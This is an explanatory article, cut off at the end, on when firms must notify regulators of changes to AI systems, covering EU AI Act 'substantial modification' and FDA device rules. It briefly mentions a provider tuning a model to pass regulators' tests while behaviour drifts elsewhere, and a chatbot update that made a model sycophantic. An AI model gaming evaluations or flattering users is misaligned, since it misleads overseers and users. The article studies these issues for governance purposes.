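# When a change must be reported: thresholds for notifying a safety regulator

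## What a duty to notify a change consists of

A regulator that licenses a nuclear plant, charters a bank or clears a medical device examines it as it stands on one date. All three keep changing afterwards, as do the AI systems that governments have begun to regulate in similar ways. A notification threshold is the rule that determines which changes a firm must report to the regulator and which it may make without reporting.

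A firm might have an approved product that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and advises whether they need urgent care. The firm updates it every two weeks. One update might fix a misaligned button, and another might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Most fall somewhere in between, such as a reworded instruction to the model or a slightly stricter filter. For each update, the firm has to decide whether to notify the regulator.

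The hypothetical firm's pace of change is realistic. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company's public log of changes to its chatbot ChatGPT, list updates to a single model, GPT-5.3 Instant, on 3 March and again on 16 March 2026. Earlier that year OpenAI also rewrote part of the standing instructions for another model and made cuts to the time a third model spends reasoning before it answers. It made one of those cuts by accident on 10 January, when it lowered a setting it had not meant to change, and it restored the setting on 4 February. However strict the reporting duty, a firm can't report a change it doesn't know it has made.

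### How an AI system changes after release

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, often many billions of numbers learned during training. Some updates change the weights, but many don't.

| Change | What the firm does | Does it alter the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains the model again on newer or additional data | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, for a task or a style | Yes, or it adds a small trained part |
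| New tools | Lets the model search the web, run code or act in other software | No |
| New system prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions that precede every conversation | No |
| Altered safeguards | Adjusts the filters and checks around the model | Usually not |
| Wider access | Opens the same system to more users or more kinds of cases | No |

The terms are less precise than the table suggests. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) counts 48 ways of adapting a trained model and points out that "fine-tuning" can mean adjusting every weight, adjusting some of them, or training a small add-on. A rule that depends on the word is therefore ambiguous too.

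Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour substantially. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a case close to the hypothetical firm's: after fine-tuning, a model recommended urgent care in 10.8% of cases, down from 29.0%. A firm can also change what its product does without training the model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) list system prompts, safety classifiers (programs that screen what goes into or comes out of a model), tool access and routing between models among the parts that providers can change without altering the weights. They observe that current governance rules apply mainly to the model, although people use the whole system. Two customers of one company may also get different systems. Anthropic's *System prompts* page explains that the company periodically updates the instructions in its Claude apps, and that these updates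 do not reach developers who connect to the model directly.

Customers make changes too. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the hypothetical example of a retailer that bought software for ranking job applicants. The human resources department lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a settings page the vendor supplied. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. In another of the paper's examples, a vendor recalibrates a hospital's surgical risk score. A separate alarm system on the ward uses that score as an input and starts to perform worse, although its own maker has not changed it.

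### The seven parts

A complete duty to notify has seven parts. Where the law leaves one of them open, the firm ends up filling it in.

The *baseline* is the version, plan or assessment with which the firm compares a change. The previous release is a poor baseline, because changes that each look trivial can add up to a large one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) directs device makers to compare each change with the device the agency most recently cleared. It must also be possible to find the baseline again. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to AI models and found that only Anthropic named a fixed, callable version as the one it had evaluated, and they gave it only partial credit. None of the nine offered outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the evaluated model. The Chinese company DeepSeek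 kept one product name, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

The *measure* is the property of a change used to decide whether it must be reported. It may be an input, such as the amount of computation spent on further training, an effect, such as the error rate, or what customers use the product for. Inputs are easier to verify but may not reflect how much a model's behaviour has changed. Afdideh and colleagues relay an objection by Hacker and Holweg that some techniques alter behaviour substantially with almost no computation. Effects are closer to what a regulator cares about, but somebody has to choose the tests, and Abraham and Bucknall concede that a provider could tune its model to those tests while its behaviour changes in areas they don't cover.

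The *threshold* is how much of the measured property is enough to require notification. Some thresholds are numbers, but many are described in words. FDA's rule covers changes that "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness, and the US nuclear rule uses "more than a minimal increase" in several kinds of risk. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* notes that the EU AI Act's definition of a substantial modification also contains no number. Even a fall from 29.0% to 10.8% therefore leaves a legal question open. The measure and threshold, applied against the baseline, make up the *trigger*, which is the condition that creates the duty once it is met.

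Several regimes contain an *exemption for foreseen changes*, because most firms know roughly what they will change next year. The AI Act's definition, which *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) sets out in full, covers only changes "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", the procedure for showing before sale that a product meets its legal requirements. In the United States, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that planned retraining then needs no new submission if it follows the plan and meets acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. A firm that describes its future changes broadly at the outset has less to report later, but the assessor has more to judge in advance.

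Another element is *who decides* whether a change meets the trigger. This is usually the firm. Self-screening is hard to avoid, because a regulator could screen every update only if it received every update. But it leaves the judgement to the party that bears the delay if the change must be notified.

The *procedure* is what the firm must do once a change meets the trigger, and it varies enough to need its own discussion below.

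Last comes the *rule for counting changes together*. Without one, a firm can split a large change into parts that each stay under the threshold, or can drift past it without any such intention. Changes that look fine one by one may also interact: in its account of a faulty ChatGPT update, 

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI judged that changes that had each looked beneficial may together have made the model sycophantic.

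### Four consequences, and two that bypass the regulator

People use "notify" for at least four different obligations. The lightest is to keep an internal record of what the firm changed and why it thought no report was necessary, which an inspector may ask to see. Under a duty to notify afterwards, the firm makes the change and tells the regulator later, often in a batch with other changes. Prior notice means telling the regulator first and, in most versions, waiting before making the change. New approval means the firm may not go ahead until the regulator has amended or reissued its authorisation.

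The most important question for the firm with the two-week cycle is whether it has to stop. Keeping a record or reporting later adds some paperwork, but prior notice with a waiting period, or a new approval, interrupts the cycle.

The US rule for nuclear plants, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), combines three of the four. The operator must keep a written evaluation of each change it makes on its own authority, send in a summary report at least every 24 months, and obtain a licence amendment before making any change that meets the trigger. The *Significant Deviation Policy* (2003), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, is mainly a duty to wait. A bank subject to this condition must give 60 days' notice before departing significantly from its business plan, and even after the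 60 days it cannot act without a written no-objection.

A procedure called notification can in substance require new approval. FDA's procedure for many devices is called "premarket notification", or 510(k), but a maker whose change requires a new 510(k) may not sell the changed device until FDA has cleared it.

A duty to notify can attach different consequences to different changes. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for AI models: a marked shift in capabilities or in what the model refuses would lead to a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would lead to updated documentation, and replacing a component, such as a filter or a system prompt, would lead to a logged disclosure within a fixed period. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and choosing real ones would take most of the effort. Still, unlike a single trigger, this design lets a small change have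 a small consequence.

The regimes in this comparison divide roughly by whether the regulator learns of a change at all. The FDA reviews some changes to medical devices before sale and lets manufacturers record others in their own files. The OCC requires certain banks, especially new ones, to give notice before they depart from their plans. European banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own models must classify changes to those models by size and get their supervisor's permission for the largest. Nuclear operators in the United States screen their own changes and submit those that exceed set criteria to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

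Elsewhere, a change leads to reassessment or publication, and the regulator may not have to be notified. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system, meaning one for a sensitive use such as hiring or medicine, is substantially modified. The first of these high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). For general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products, EU rules and US state laws combine notices to authorities with documentation and published reports. AI companies' own safety policies commit them to test a model again once it has changed by more than a threshold that each company sets for itself.

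### Two errors

If the reporting threshold is too low, the regulator receives more reports of harmless updates than it can review, and firms put off repairs because each one means paperwork or a wait. If it is too high, firms release dangerous changes without the regulator seeing them.

Suppose a regulator oversees products that together receive 1,000 updates a year, roughly what 40 firms on a two-week cycle produce, and that 20 of those updates are dangerous. Each update is measured by how many percentage points it raises or lowers the share of urgent cases that the software misses. The figures are invented, but they follow a common pattern in which big shifts are rare and more often dangerous than small ones.

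| Firms must report | Reports a year | Dangerous updates reported | Dangerous updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Shifts of 0.5 points or more | 298 | 18 | 2 |
| Shifts of 1 point or more | 115 | 15 | 5 |
| Shifts of 2 points or more | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 points to 1 adds 85 reports and reveals 5 more dangerous updates, or 17 reports for each update. Lowering it from 1 point to 0.5 adds 61 reports for each further dangerous update found. Finding the last two dangerous updates requires 351 reports each.

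It gets worse if the regulator's staff are few. Say they can examine 150 reports a year. With the threshold at 1 point they read all 115 and see 15 dangerous updates. With the threshold at 0.5 they receive 298, and if they pick 150 at random they can expect to see about 9. The stricter rule has made them less likely to find the danger. (Reading the largest shifts first would repair most of the damage, so it matters that a report states the size of the change.)

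The two dangerous updates with shifts below 0.5 points are a different problem. The software may have got worse for one small group of patients and slightly better for everyone else, so the average barely changed. A better measure, such as one that looks at each group separately, would fix this and could also spare the regulator some of the harmless reports.

A threshold that ignores whether a change improves or worsens safety does the most harm when the change is a repair. If the firm found a fault that made its software overlook urgent cases, and the correction cut the missed share by a full point, a 60-day wait like the OCC's would keep patients on the faulty version through four more release dates. CERRE warns that reading "substantial modification" broadly would discourage firms from improving their systems. It recommends excluding routine updates, possibly with a periodic check on their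 combined effect as a safeguard. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input. Firms like these gain from a high threshold, but the incentive CERRE describes is still real.

Much the same dilemma arises in work that is not about notifying regulators. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) write about clinicians who rely on a system. They argue that disclosing every change would overload users, that disclosing nothing would undermine their grounds for trusting the output, and that stopping updates would not solve the problem because the system would gradually stop fitting the world around it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on AI that government agencies use themselves, warns that full legal process for every minor adjustment would halt deployment, and proposes extra process only when an update moves outcomes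 past a threshold defined in advance.

Defining in advance which changes must be reported is contentious because every firm under the rule has a stake in the answer. The National Law Review recounts that FDA's 2011 draft on which device changes need a new submission caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start over.

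## When a change makes a high-risk AI system new under EU law

The EU AI Act treats a high-risk system as new after a substantial modification, so the system needs a new conformity assessment. The provider, the firm that puts the system on the market under its own name, must obtain that assessment.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules and simplified some of them. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) did not change. Articles 25(1) and 43(4), which give the definition its effect, did not change either.

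### The definition, element by element

A change counts as substantial only if it comes after the system has gone on the market or into service and the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the technical requirements for high-risk systems or modify the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

A system goes on the market when someone first supplies it in the EU, and into service when a customer receives it for first use or the provider starts using it itself. Any change the developer makes before then is ordinary development. But firms often try out an updated version on a fraction of their live users, and CERRE points out that such a trial could count as either research on the next version or deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but the exemption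 excludes testing in real-world conditions, so a vendor can't assume that a small trial is exempt.

Changes are measured against the initial conformity assessment, not against the most recent version of the system. The assessment therefore serves both as proof that the system was lawful when released and as a record of which changes the provider may make later without starting again. Under the definition, a change falls within that record if it was either foreseen or planned. For example, a provider may plan to retrain its model every quarter, and merely foresee that customers will give it messier data than it was trained on.

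The requirements include risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It is hard to say exactly when a change has "affected" compliance with them. The more natural reading is that the change has undermined the evidence of compliance. For example, a new version may differ so much from the one the provider tested that the old tests no longer show whether it is accurate enough. "Affected" can hardly mean that the system has stopped complying, because such a system is unlawful anyway and a duty to reassess it would add little. CERRE takes a similar view and includes changes after which a system meets the requirements "to a different degree", such as retraining that alters accuracy for some groups of people, or new tools that let a system act more autonomously.

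On that reading improvements count too, since a model that makes fewer errors also meets the accuracy requirement to a different degree.

*Recital 128*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, sets an even lower threshold by covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A recital can guide the reading of an article but can't override it, so a provider that moves its software to a new operating system and gets identical results has a good argument that it has made no substantial modification.

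A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use, as described in the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A new brochure can therefore widen the intended purpose even if the code hasn't changed.

### Systems that keep learning

Some systems keep adjusting themselves in use, for instance by learning from users' feedback. They would be almost impossible to sell if every adjustment could be a substantial modification. The fourth paragraph of *Article 43*, in Holistic AI's copy with the 2026 amendments, exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider "pre-determined" at the initial conformity assessment and described in the technical documentation. According to Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed those changes at that time. CERRE warns that the exemption may no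 longer protect a system that drifts outside the limits in the risk assessment.

The exemption is narrow. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits software that updates itself overnight but doesn't obviously fit a fixed model that a vendor retrains twice a year and ships as a new version. That vendor has to rely on the general wording of Article 3(23), which is looser. A learning system's changes must be pre-determined and documented, while other changes need only have been foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. The wording leaves open how precisely.

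### The modifier can become the provider

Under Article 25, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, including a customer or reseller, becomes its provider and takes on all the duties of that role. The same applies to a firm that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to build a tool that filters job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has made no technical change to the chat system.

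The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it still has to help the new provider. The omnibus specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

The original provider may never learn that a successor exists. CERRE finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a modifier to notify the original provider, and a supplier with many customers can hardly monitor what each one builds.

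### Who hears about the change

The modified system needs a new assessment even if the same customer keeps using it. Providers must also register high-risk systems in an EU database, so a system the law treats as new presumably needs its own entry. For most high-risk systems, this entry is the closest equivalent to notifying an authority under the rule. The type of product determines how much outside scrutiny the change receives.

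| High-risk system | Who carries out the new assessment | Changes that the provider must report to a notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Software for recruitment, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider | None |
| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied official standards and chooses to do so | If a notified body issued the certificate: any change that could affect compliance or intended purpose |
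| Medical devices and some other separately regulated products | Whoever the product's own legislation designates | Changes to the quality management system or to the list of AI systems it covers, plus whatever the product's own legislation requires |

The duties in the right-hand column come from the European Commission's *Annex VII*, which sets out the procedure for assessment by a notified body. The amended Article 43 still relies on this procedure. Under point 4.7, a provider must tell the notified body that issued its certificate about any intended change that "could affect" compliance or intended purpose. It must also report any such change that it discovers after the change has occurred. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to its certificate.

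This trigger appears lower than the one in Article 3(23). "Could affect" covers more than "is affected", and point 4.7 contains no exemption for changes foreseen at the outset. On a plain reading, a provider therefore has to report even planned retraining, though it might argue that a change already examined in the first assessment can't affect compliance. The notified body, rather than the provider, decides whether a reported change is substantial.

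Point 3.4 concerns the quality management system, the written procedures by which a firm designs, tests and monitors its products. The firm must report "any intended change", however small, to the approved procedures or to the list of AI systems they cover. It doesn't have to report a new version of a listed system under this point if the version was developed under the same procedures.

The omnibus rewrote Article 43(3) so that point 3.4 now applies to AI in products such as medical devices. Point 4.7 is not on the list of provisions that apply to them. As a result, a device maker must report a new testing procedure to its notified body under the AI Act, but medical device law determines whether it must report a new model.

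A notified body is usually separate from the regulator, but when a biometric system is for the police, an immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, Article 43 gives the notified body's role to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. Most providers of biometric systems could avoid outside assessment by following official standards, but few such standards exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for the high-risk rules, on quality management, had been published by then. Unless the others arrive in time, or the Commission issues its own specifications, these providers will need a notified body.

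### The older test, and its cousin in cybersecurity law

The AI Act's definition comes from general EU product law. CERRE sets out the test in the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's 2022 handbook on that law. A modified product counts as new if (1) its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way not foreseen in the initial risk assessment, (2) the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased, and (3) somebody supplies the modified product or puts it into service.

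Article 3(23) of the AI Act lacks the *Blue Guide*'s condition about hazard and risk. Under that condition, a product doesn't become new if a change only makes it safer, or if a new purpose brings no new hazard or extra risk. Read literally, the AI Act covers both kinds of change. Providers have some grounds for reading the condition into the Act, because Recital 128 describes the rule as in line with the "commonly established notion" of substantial modification. But the *Blue Guide* isn't binding, so relying on it would be risky.

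Under the *Blue Guide*, a manufacturer carrying out a new conformity assessment also need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification left unchanged. Software updates can count as maintenance as long as they don't affect compliance.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and connected devices, defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act. The European Commission has already explained the term for that law in non-binding guidance with 67 practical examples, issued in July 2026 and announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a software update is a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects compliance.

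A patch that closes a security hole usually isn't a substantial modification, even if the engineers had to rewrite a lot of code. It can be one if it also changes which other components the product depends on, in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission amended the guidance to make this point. The recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced on the website Springlex, give another example. Adding a new input element to an application gives attackers one more place to try, so it can be a substantial modification whether the developer ships it separately or with a security fix.

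CERRE recommends borrowing the method of this guidance for the AI Act, but not its thresholds. One difficulty is that retraining can change all of a model's outputs at once, while a security patch tends to have a limited effect. Retraining may reduce errors overall but increase them for one group of people. A test for new or increased risks would work for AI only if the provider measured results for each group separately.

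### A recruitment tool and four variants

CERRE's paper, written by the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr, applies the definition to software that screens job applications. A retailer buys a tool that the vendor assessed only for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's human resources department then reconfigures it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the vendor's assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are very likely a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. Promotion is a separate high-risk use in the Act's list, and both the data and the video feature are new.

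Schnurr then changes the facts in four ways and leaves the results open, though the definition suggests an answer each time.

Suppose the retailer leaves the tool alone but uses it for every job it advertises, including managers and accountants. This is probably a substantial modification, because the assessment covered only entry-level retail jobs and the legal meaning of intended purpose includes the context of use. A respectable counterargument is that Article 3(23) requires a change to the system, and the retailer has changed only how it uses it. On that view, the retailer may be in breach for using the tool outside its instructions, but it hasn't become a provider. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on cases like this, where a system's purpose expands within one listed use.

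In another variant, the department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. If the vendor planned for this in its assessment, the retraining isn't a substantial modification. If it didn't, the retraining probably is one, since Schnurr acknowledges that performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. The retailer therefore depends on the vendor's assessment having covered retraining by customers, on data that the vendor may never see.

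Lowering the shortlist cut-off or changing the scoring weights on the vendor's settings page is probably not a substantial modification, because a vendor that supplies such a page should expect customers to use it. But a vendor can foresee that customers will change a setting without having tested every value itself. In an invented example, 30% of men and 15% of women reach the shortlist at a cut-off of 70 points, while 50% of men and 40% of women reach it at 60. Lowering the cut-off raises women's chances from half of men's to four-fifths, and raising it back to 70 would undo this. A vendor that wants such adjustments to count as foreseen should test a range of settings and lock the rest.

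In the fourth change, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one. This is the strongest case of the four for a substantial modification. Schnurr stipulates that the swap significantly affects predictive accuracy, which is one of the requirements. The exemption for learning systems doesn't apply, because the vendor replaced the old model and the change didn't come from learning. The vendor could avoid a substantial modification only if its first assessment had anticipated the swap. It couldn't have tested a model that didn't exist yet, but it could have set the tests that any replacement would have to pass. If accuracy went up and no new hazard appeared, the swap would still be a substantial modification under the literal wording of the AI Act, but not under the *Blue Guide*.

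### The incentive to foresee everything

In all four variants, the answer depends heavily on what the vendor wrote down before it sold the first copy. Schnurr calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice for the provider, and vendors have a clear incentive to foresee as much as possible.

Vendors may have the opposite incentive for changes that customers make. A customer whose changes go beyond the vendor's assessment becomes the provider and takes over the legal duties for the modified system, so a vendor can benefit from a narrow assessment. A vendor acting on both incentives would describe its own future updates broadly and its customers' permitted changes narrowly.

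A broad assessment takes more work if the vendor has to back it with evidence. Covering all jobs requires test data for all jobs, and covering retraining requires a limit on how far the results may move. But Article 3(23) does not explicitly require such evidence. On the loosest reading, a provider could exempt every later update by writing that it may update the model from time to time. An authority would probably reject that reading if it came across the document, but no outsider has to approve the assessment for recruitment software in advance, so vendors are more tempted to rely on it. The Commission could close much of this gap by accepting a change as foreseen only if the assessment names it, limits its effects and includes a test of those limits. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work on roughly that principle.

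Schnurr argues that applying the rule to routine updates would be disproportionate, and he adds that the Act already obliges firms to monitor high-risk systems after sale. He acknowledges the worry that exempting these updates could leave the rule with little effect, because a series of them can make a system very different from the one the provider assessed.

The weight of the proportionality argument depends on who would have to do the work. A vendor of recruitment software assesses its own system, needs no outside approval and can probably reuse its tests for whatever the update did not change. A strict rule would require testing and paperwork, much of which a careful vendor would do anyway. A provider that needs a notified body also faces fees and delay. The burden is heaviest for a customer such as the retailer, which could become responsible for the documentation, quality management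 and registration of software it did not write. This is a reason to read the rule strictly for vendors and leniently for customers that stay within the vendor's settings, although the definition does not make that distinction.

### Missing guidelines and approaching dates

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, which reproduces the amended text, contains a duty for the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. It sets no deadline for them, and none had appeared by early December 2026. The high-risk guidelines that the Commission released in draft on 19 May, on which Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports, deal with whether a system is high-risk in the first place. For the missing guidelines, Schnurr suggests general criteria together with lists of changes that do and don't count, as EU guidance on medical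 device software already has. He wants them to cover changes outside the model too, such as new filters, revised system prompts and different arrangements for human oversight.

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Software makers got guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act more than sixteen months before its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Vendors of recruitment software now have less than a year before the high-risk rules apply.

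The European Parliament and Council explain in the omnibus's recitals that if a type and model of system is on the market before the rules apply, its provider may keep selling it without extra obligations as long as the design stays the same. Any significant change to the design after the cut-off date makes the system subject to all the high-risk duties. The Cyber Resilience Act is less strict. According to Orrick, a substantial modification to an older product doesn't oblige anyone to bring the whole product into compliance. Under the AI Act, a vendor has good reason to release its software before December 2027 and to describe every later redesign as minor.

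## How the FDA treats changes to medical devices, including changes agreed in advance

The European Commission has not yet explained which changes make an AI system new, but the FDA first published guidance on the equivalent question for medical devices in January 1997.

A device can reach the US market by three main routes. Most makers file a 510(k), a notification in which they argue that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale, called the predicate. A new kind of device with no predicate can go through a De Novo request if its risk is low or moderate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the maker must prove safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate.

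Nearly all AI devices reach the market through a 510(k). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices that the FDA allowed onto the market up to 2023. Of these, 668 had a 510(k), 20 went through De Novo and 3 had a PMA. De Novo devices also follow the 510(k) rule when they change, so that rule matters most for AI.

### The test for a cleared device

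The regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires a new 510(k) for a major change in a device's intended use and for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as a significant change in its design or energy source.

Neither part of the rule sets a numerical threshold. In its 2017 guidance on software changes, the FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently. The guidance isn't binding, but it explains how the FDA thinks a manufacturer should decide whether to report a change.

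Because the requirement covers any change that "could" have a significant effect, a maker whose risk assessment concludes that a change could do so must file a 510(k), even if the new version then passes every routine test. If the assessment concludes that no 510(k) is necessary, good test results can confirm that decision, but unexpected results mean the maker has to go through the assessment again.

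Improvements can also require a new 510(k). A maker that sets out to improve clinical outcomes significantly, or to reduce a known risk, will probably need one for that reason alone. The EU AI Act, read literally, treats improvements the same way.

Engineers normally rate a risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. This is harder for software because its faults are systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure every time. Engineers therefore can't use traditional statistics to estimate a failure rate, as they can for a part that wears out. When a maker can't estimate the overall probability of harm, the FDA tells it to rate the risk by severity alone, so an unlikely fatal error counts as much as a likely one.

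### Four questions for a software change

The guidance turns the test into a flowchart, which asks roughly the following.

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
2. Does it only return the software to the specification of the most recently cleared version?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm, or the controls that guard against one?
4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the intended use?

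The maker usually doesn't have to file if the answer to question 1 or 2 is yes, but usually does if the answer to question 3 or 4 is yes.

The first half of Question 3 covers a change only if it creates or modifies a hazard or the cause of one, the possible harm is serious, and the cleared device has no safeguard that already keeps the risk acceptable. Harm is serious if it is at least an injury that needs professional medical treatment. The maker has to rate the harm as it would be without any safeguards, so that an effective safeguard doesn't hide the danger a change introduces. The second half covers changes that make a new or altered safeguard necessary to prevent significant harm. Adding a backup for a safeguard that already worked usually doesn't count.

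Suppose that the firm with the two-week update cycle, whose software advises patients whether they need urgent care, holds a 510(k) clearance. Its updates might sort like this:

| Update | What decides it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Patch that closes a security hole and does nothing else | Question 1 | Internal record |
| Button moved back to where the specification puts it | Question 2 | Internal record |
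| Repair of a fault that made the software miss more urgent cases than the cleared version | Question 2 | Internal record |
| Retraining meant to miss far fewer urgent cases than the cleared version | Intent to improve effectiveness significantly | New 510(k) |
| Newer language model in place of the old one | Questions 3 and 4 | New 510(k) |

A firm can release the repair in the third row at once, so the FDA's rule avoids some of the harm that a waiting period causes when a firm is fixing a fault. The exemption covers only repairs that restore the device to its cleared specification. If the firm finds that the cleared version was too weak and wants to improve on it, it probably has to file and wait for clearance. A recall correction that alters the device rather than restoring it may also need a new 510(k).

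A reworded instruction to the language model is harder to classify. The FDA observes that a change is less likely to have unintended effects when programmers have divided the software into clearly separated modules. A large language model has no modules in this sense, and a one-sentence edit to its instructions might alter any of its answers. By the FDA's reasoning, such an edit deserves careful review under question 4, even if it looks like copy-editing to the firm. The guidance predates products like this one, and its flowchart doesn't specify how many test cases that review requires.

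### The record that stays with the firm

If the maker decides that no 510(k) is necessary, it records the change and its reasons in a file but doesn't send the file to anyone. The main check on the maker's judgement is that an FDA investigator can demand to see the file.

The FDA's quality system rules require these records. A new version took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar.

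Firms often bundle several changes into one release, and must then assess each change separately and all of them together. If only one change needs a 510(k), the firm can release the others immediately, provided they work without it. The firm with the two-week cycle could therefore hold back its new language model and keep shipping everything else.

The FDA learns of some of the filed changes later. When a maker next submits a 510(k), it should describe the earlier changes it made on its own authority, at the same level of detail as its first submission. For example, it should include a reworded warning but not a different resistor on a circuit board. A maker that never needs another 510(k) doesn't have to provide this description.

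### The last cleared version as the baseline

Under the 2017 guidance, each time a maker changes a device, it should compare the modified version with the "original device", which is the one described in the most recently cleared 510(k). If the FDA authorised the device through De Novo and has cleared no 510(k) for it since, the baseline is the De Novo version. The maker should file a new 510(k) when the cumulative effect of the changes since that baseline crosses the threshold.

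Suppose the urgent-care software missed 4.0% of urgent cases when the FDA cleared it, and each update adds 0.3 percentage points. The firm has decided that a rise of one point would be significant. (The figures are invented, and the FDA sets no such threshold.) The firm has to file before releasing the fourth update, because that update brings the total rise since clearance to 1.2 points. Comparing each update only with the previous release would show a rise of 0.3 points every time, however many updates the firm made.

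"Original" is slightly misleading, because this baseline moves. If the FDA clears the version that misses 5.2%, the next series of updates starts from 5.2%. Small changes the firm made on its own authority in the meantime also become part of the new baseline. The comparison therefore controls drift between two clearances, but it does much less to control drift across several clearances or along chains of devices that the FDA has cleared by comparison with one another.

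### Devices that need full approval

The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval (PMA). The maker must file a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, whether or not the effect is significant.

The type of filing depends on the size of the change. A significant change that needs substantial clinical data requires a panel-track supplement. Other significant changes, such as many design changes, require a 180-day supplement. For a minor change, the FDA may agree to a real-time supplement, which the agency and the maker review together in a meeting or similar setting. Some changes to manufacturing methods need only a 30-day notice. Changes that affect neither safety nor effectiveness go into periodic reports to the FDA.

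So the FDA learns of small changes to a PMA device that the maker of a 510(k) device would only record in its own files. The PMA rules are close to the graded system that Abraham and Bucknall propose for AI models. Only 3 of the 691 AI devices were subject to the PMA rules.

### Changes agreed in advance

Under the ordinary rule, a firm that wants to retrain its model every three months could have to file four 510(k)s a year. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) write in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* that approval takes more than a year for some AI devices. A surgeons' society warns in a white paper, *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, that reviewing every iteration could delay improvements that would benefit patients.

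The FDA proposed a remedy in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave it a firm legal basis in December 2022. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the agency to approve or clear a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for a device. A change consistent with the plan needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement. In 2024 the FDA added matching exceptions to its regulations.

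Section 515C also lets the FDA require that a plan include labelling for the device as it changes, performance requirements for each change, and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as the plan intended.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three-part plan set out in the 2024 edition. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. If the agency can't resolve its doubts about the plan, it may still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan, so an overambitious plan delays authorisation but needn't prevent it.

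A plan covers only changes that would otherwise require a submission. The maker still handles smaller ones through its own records.

#### The description of modifications

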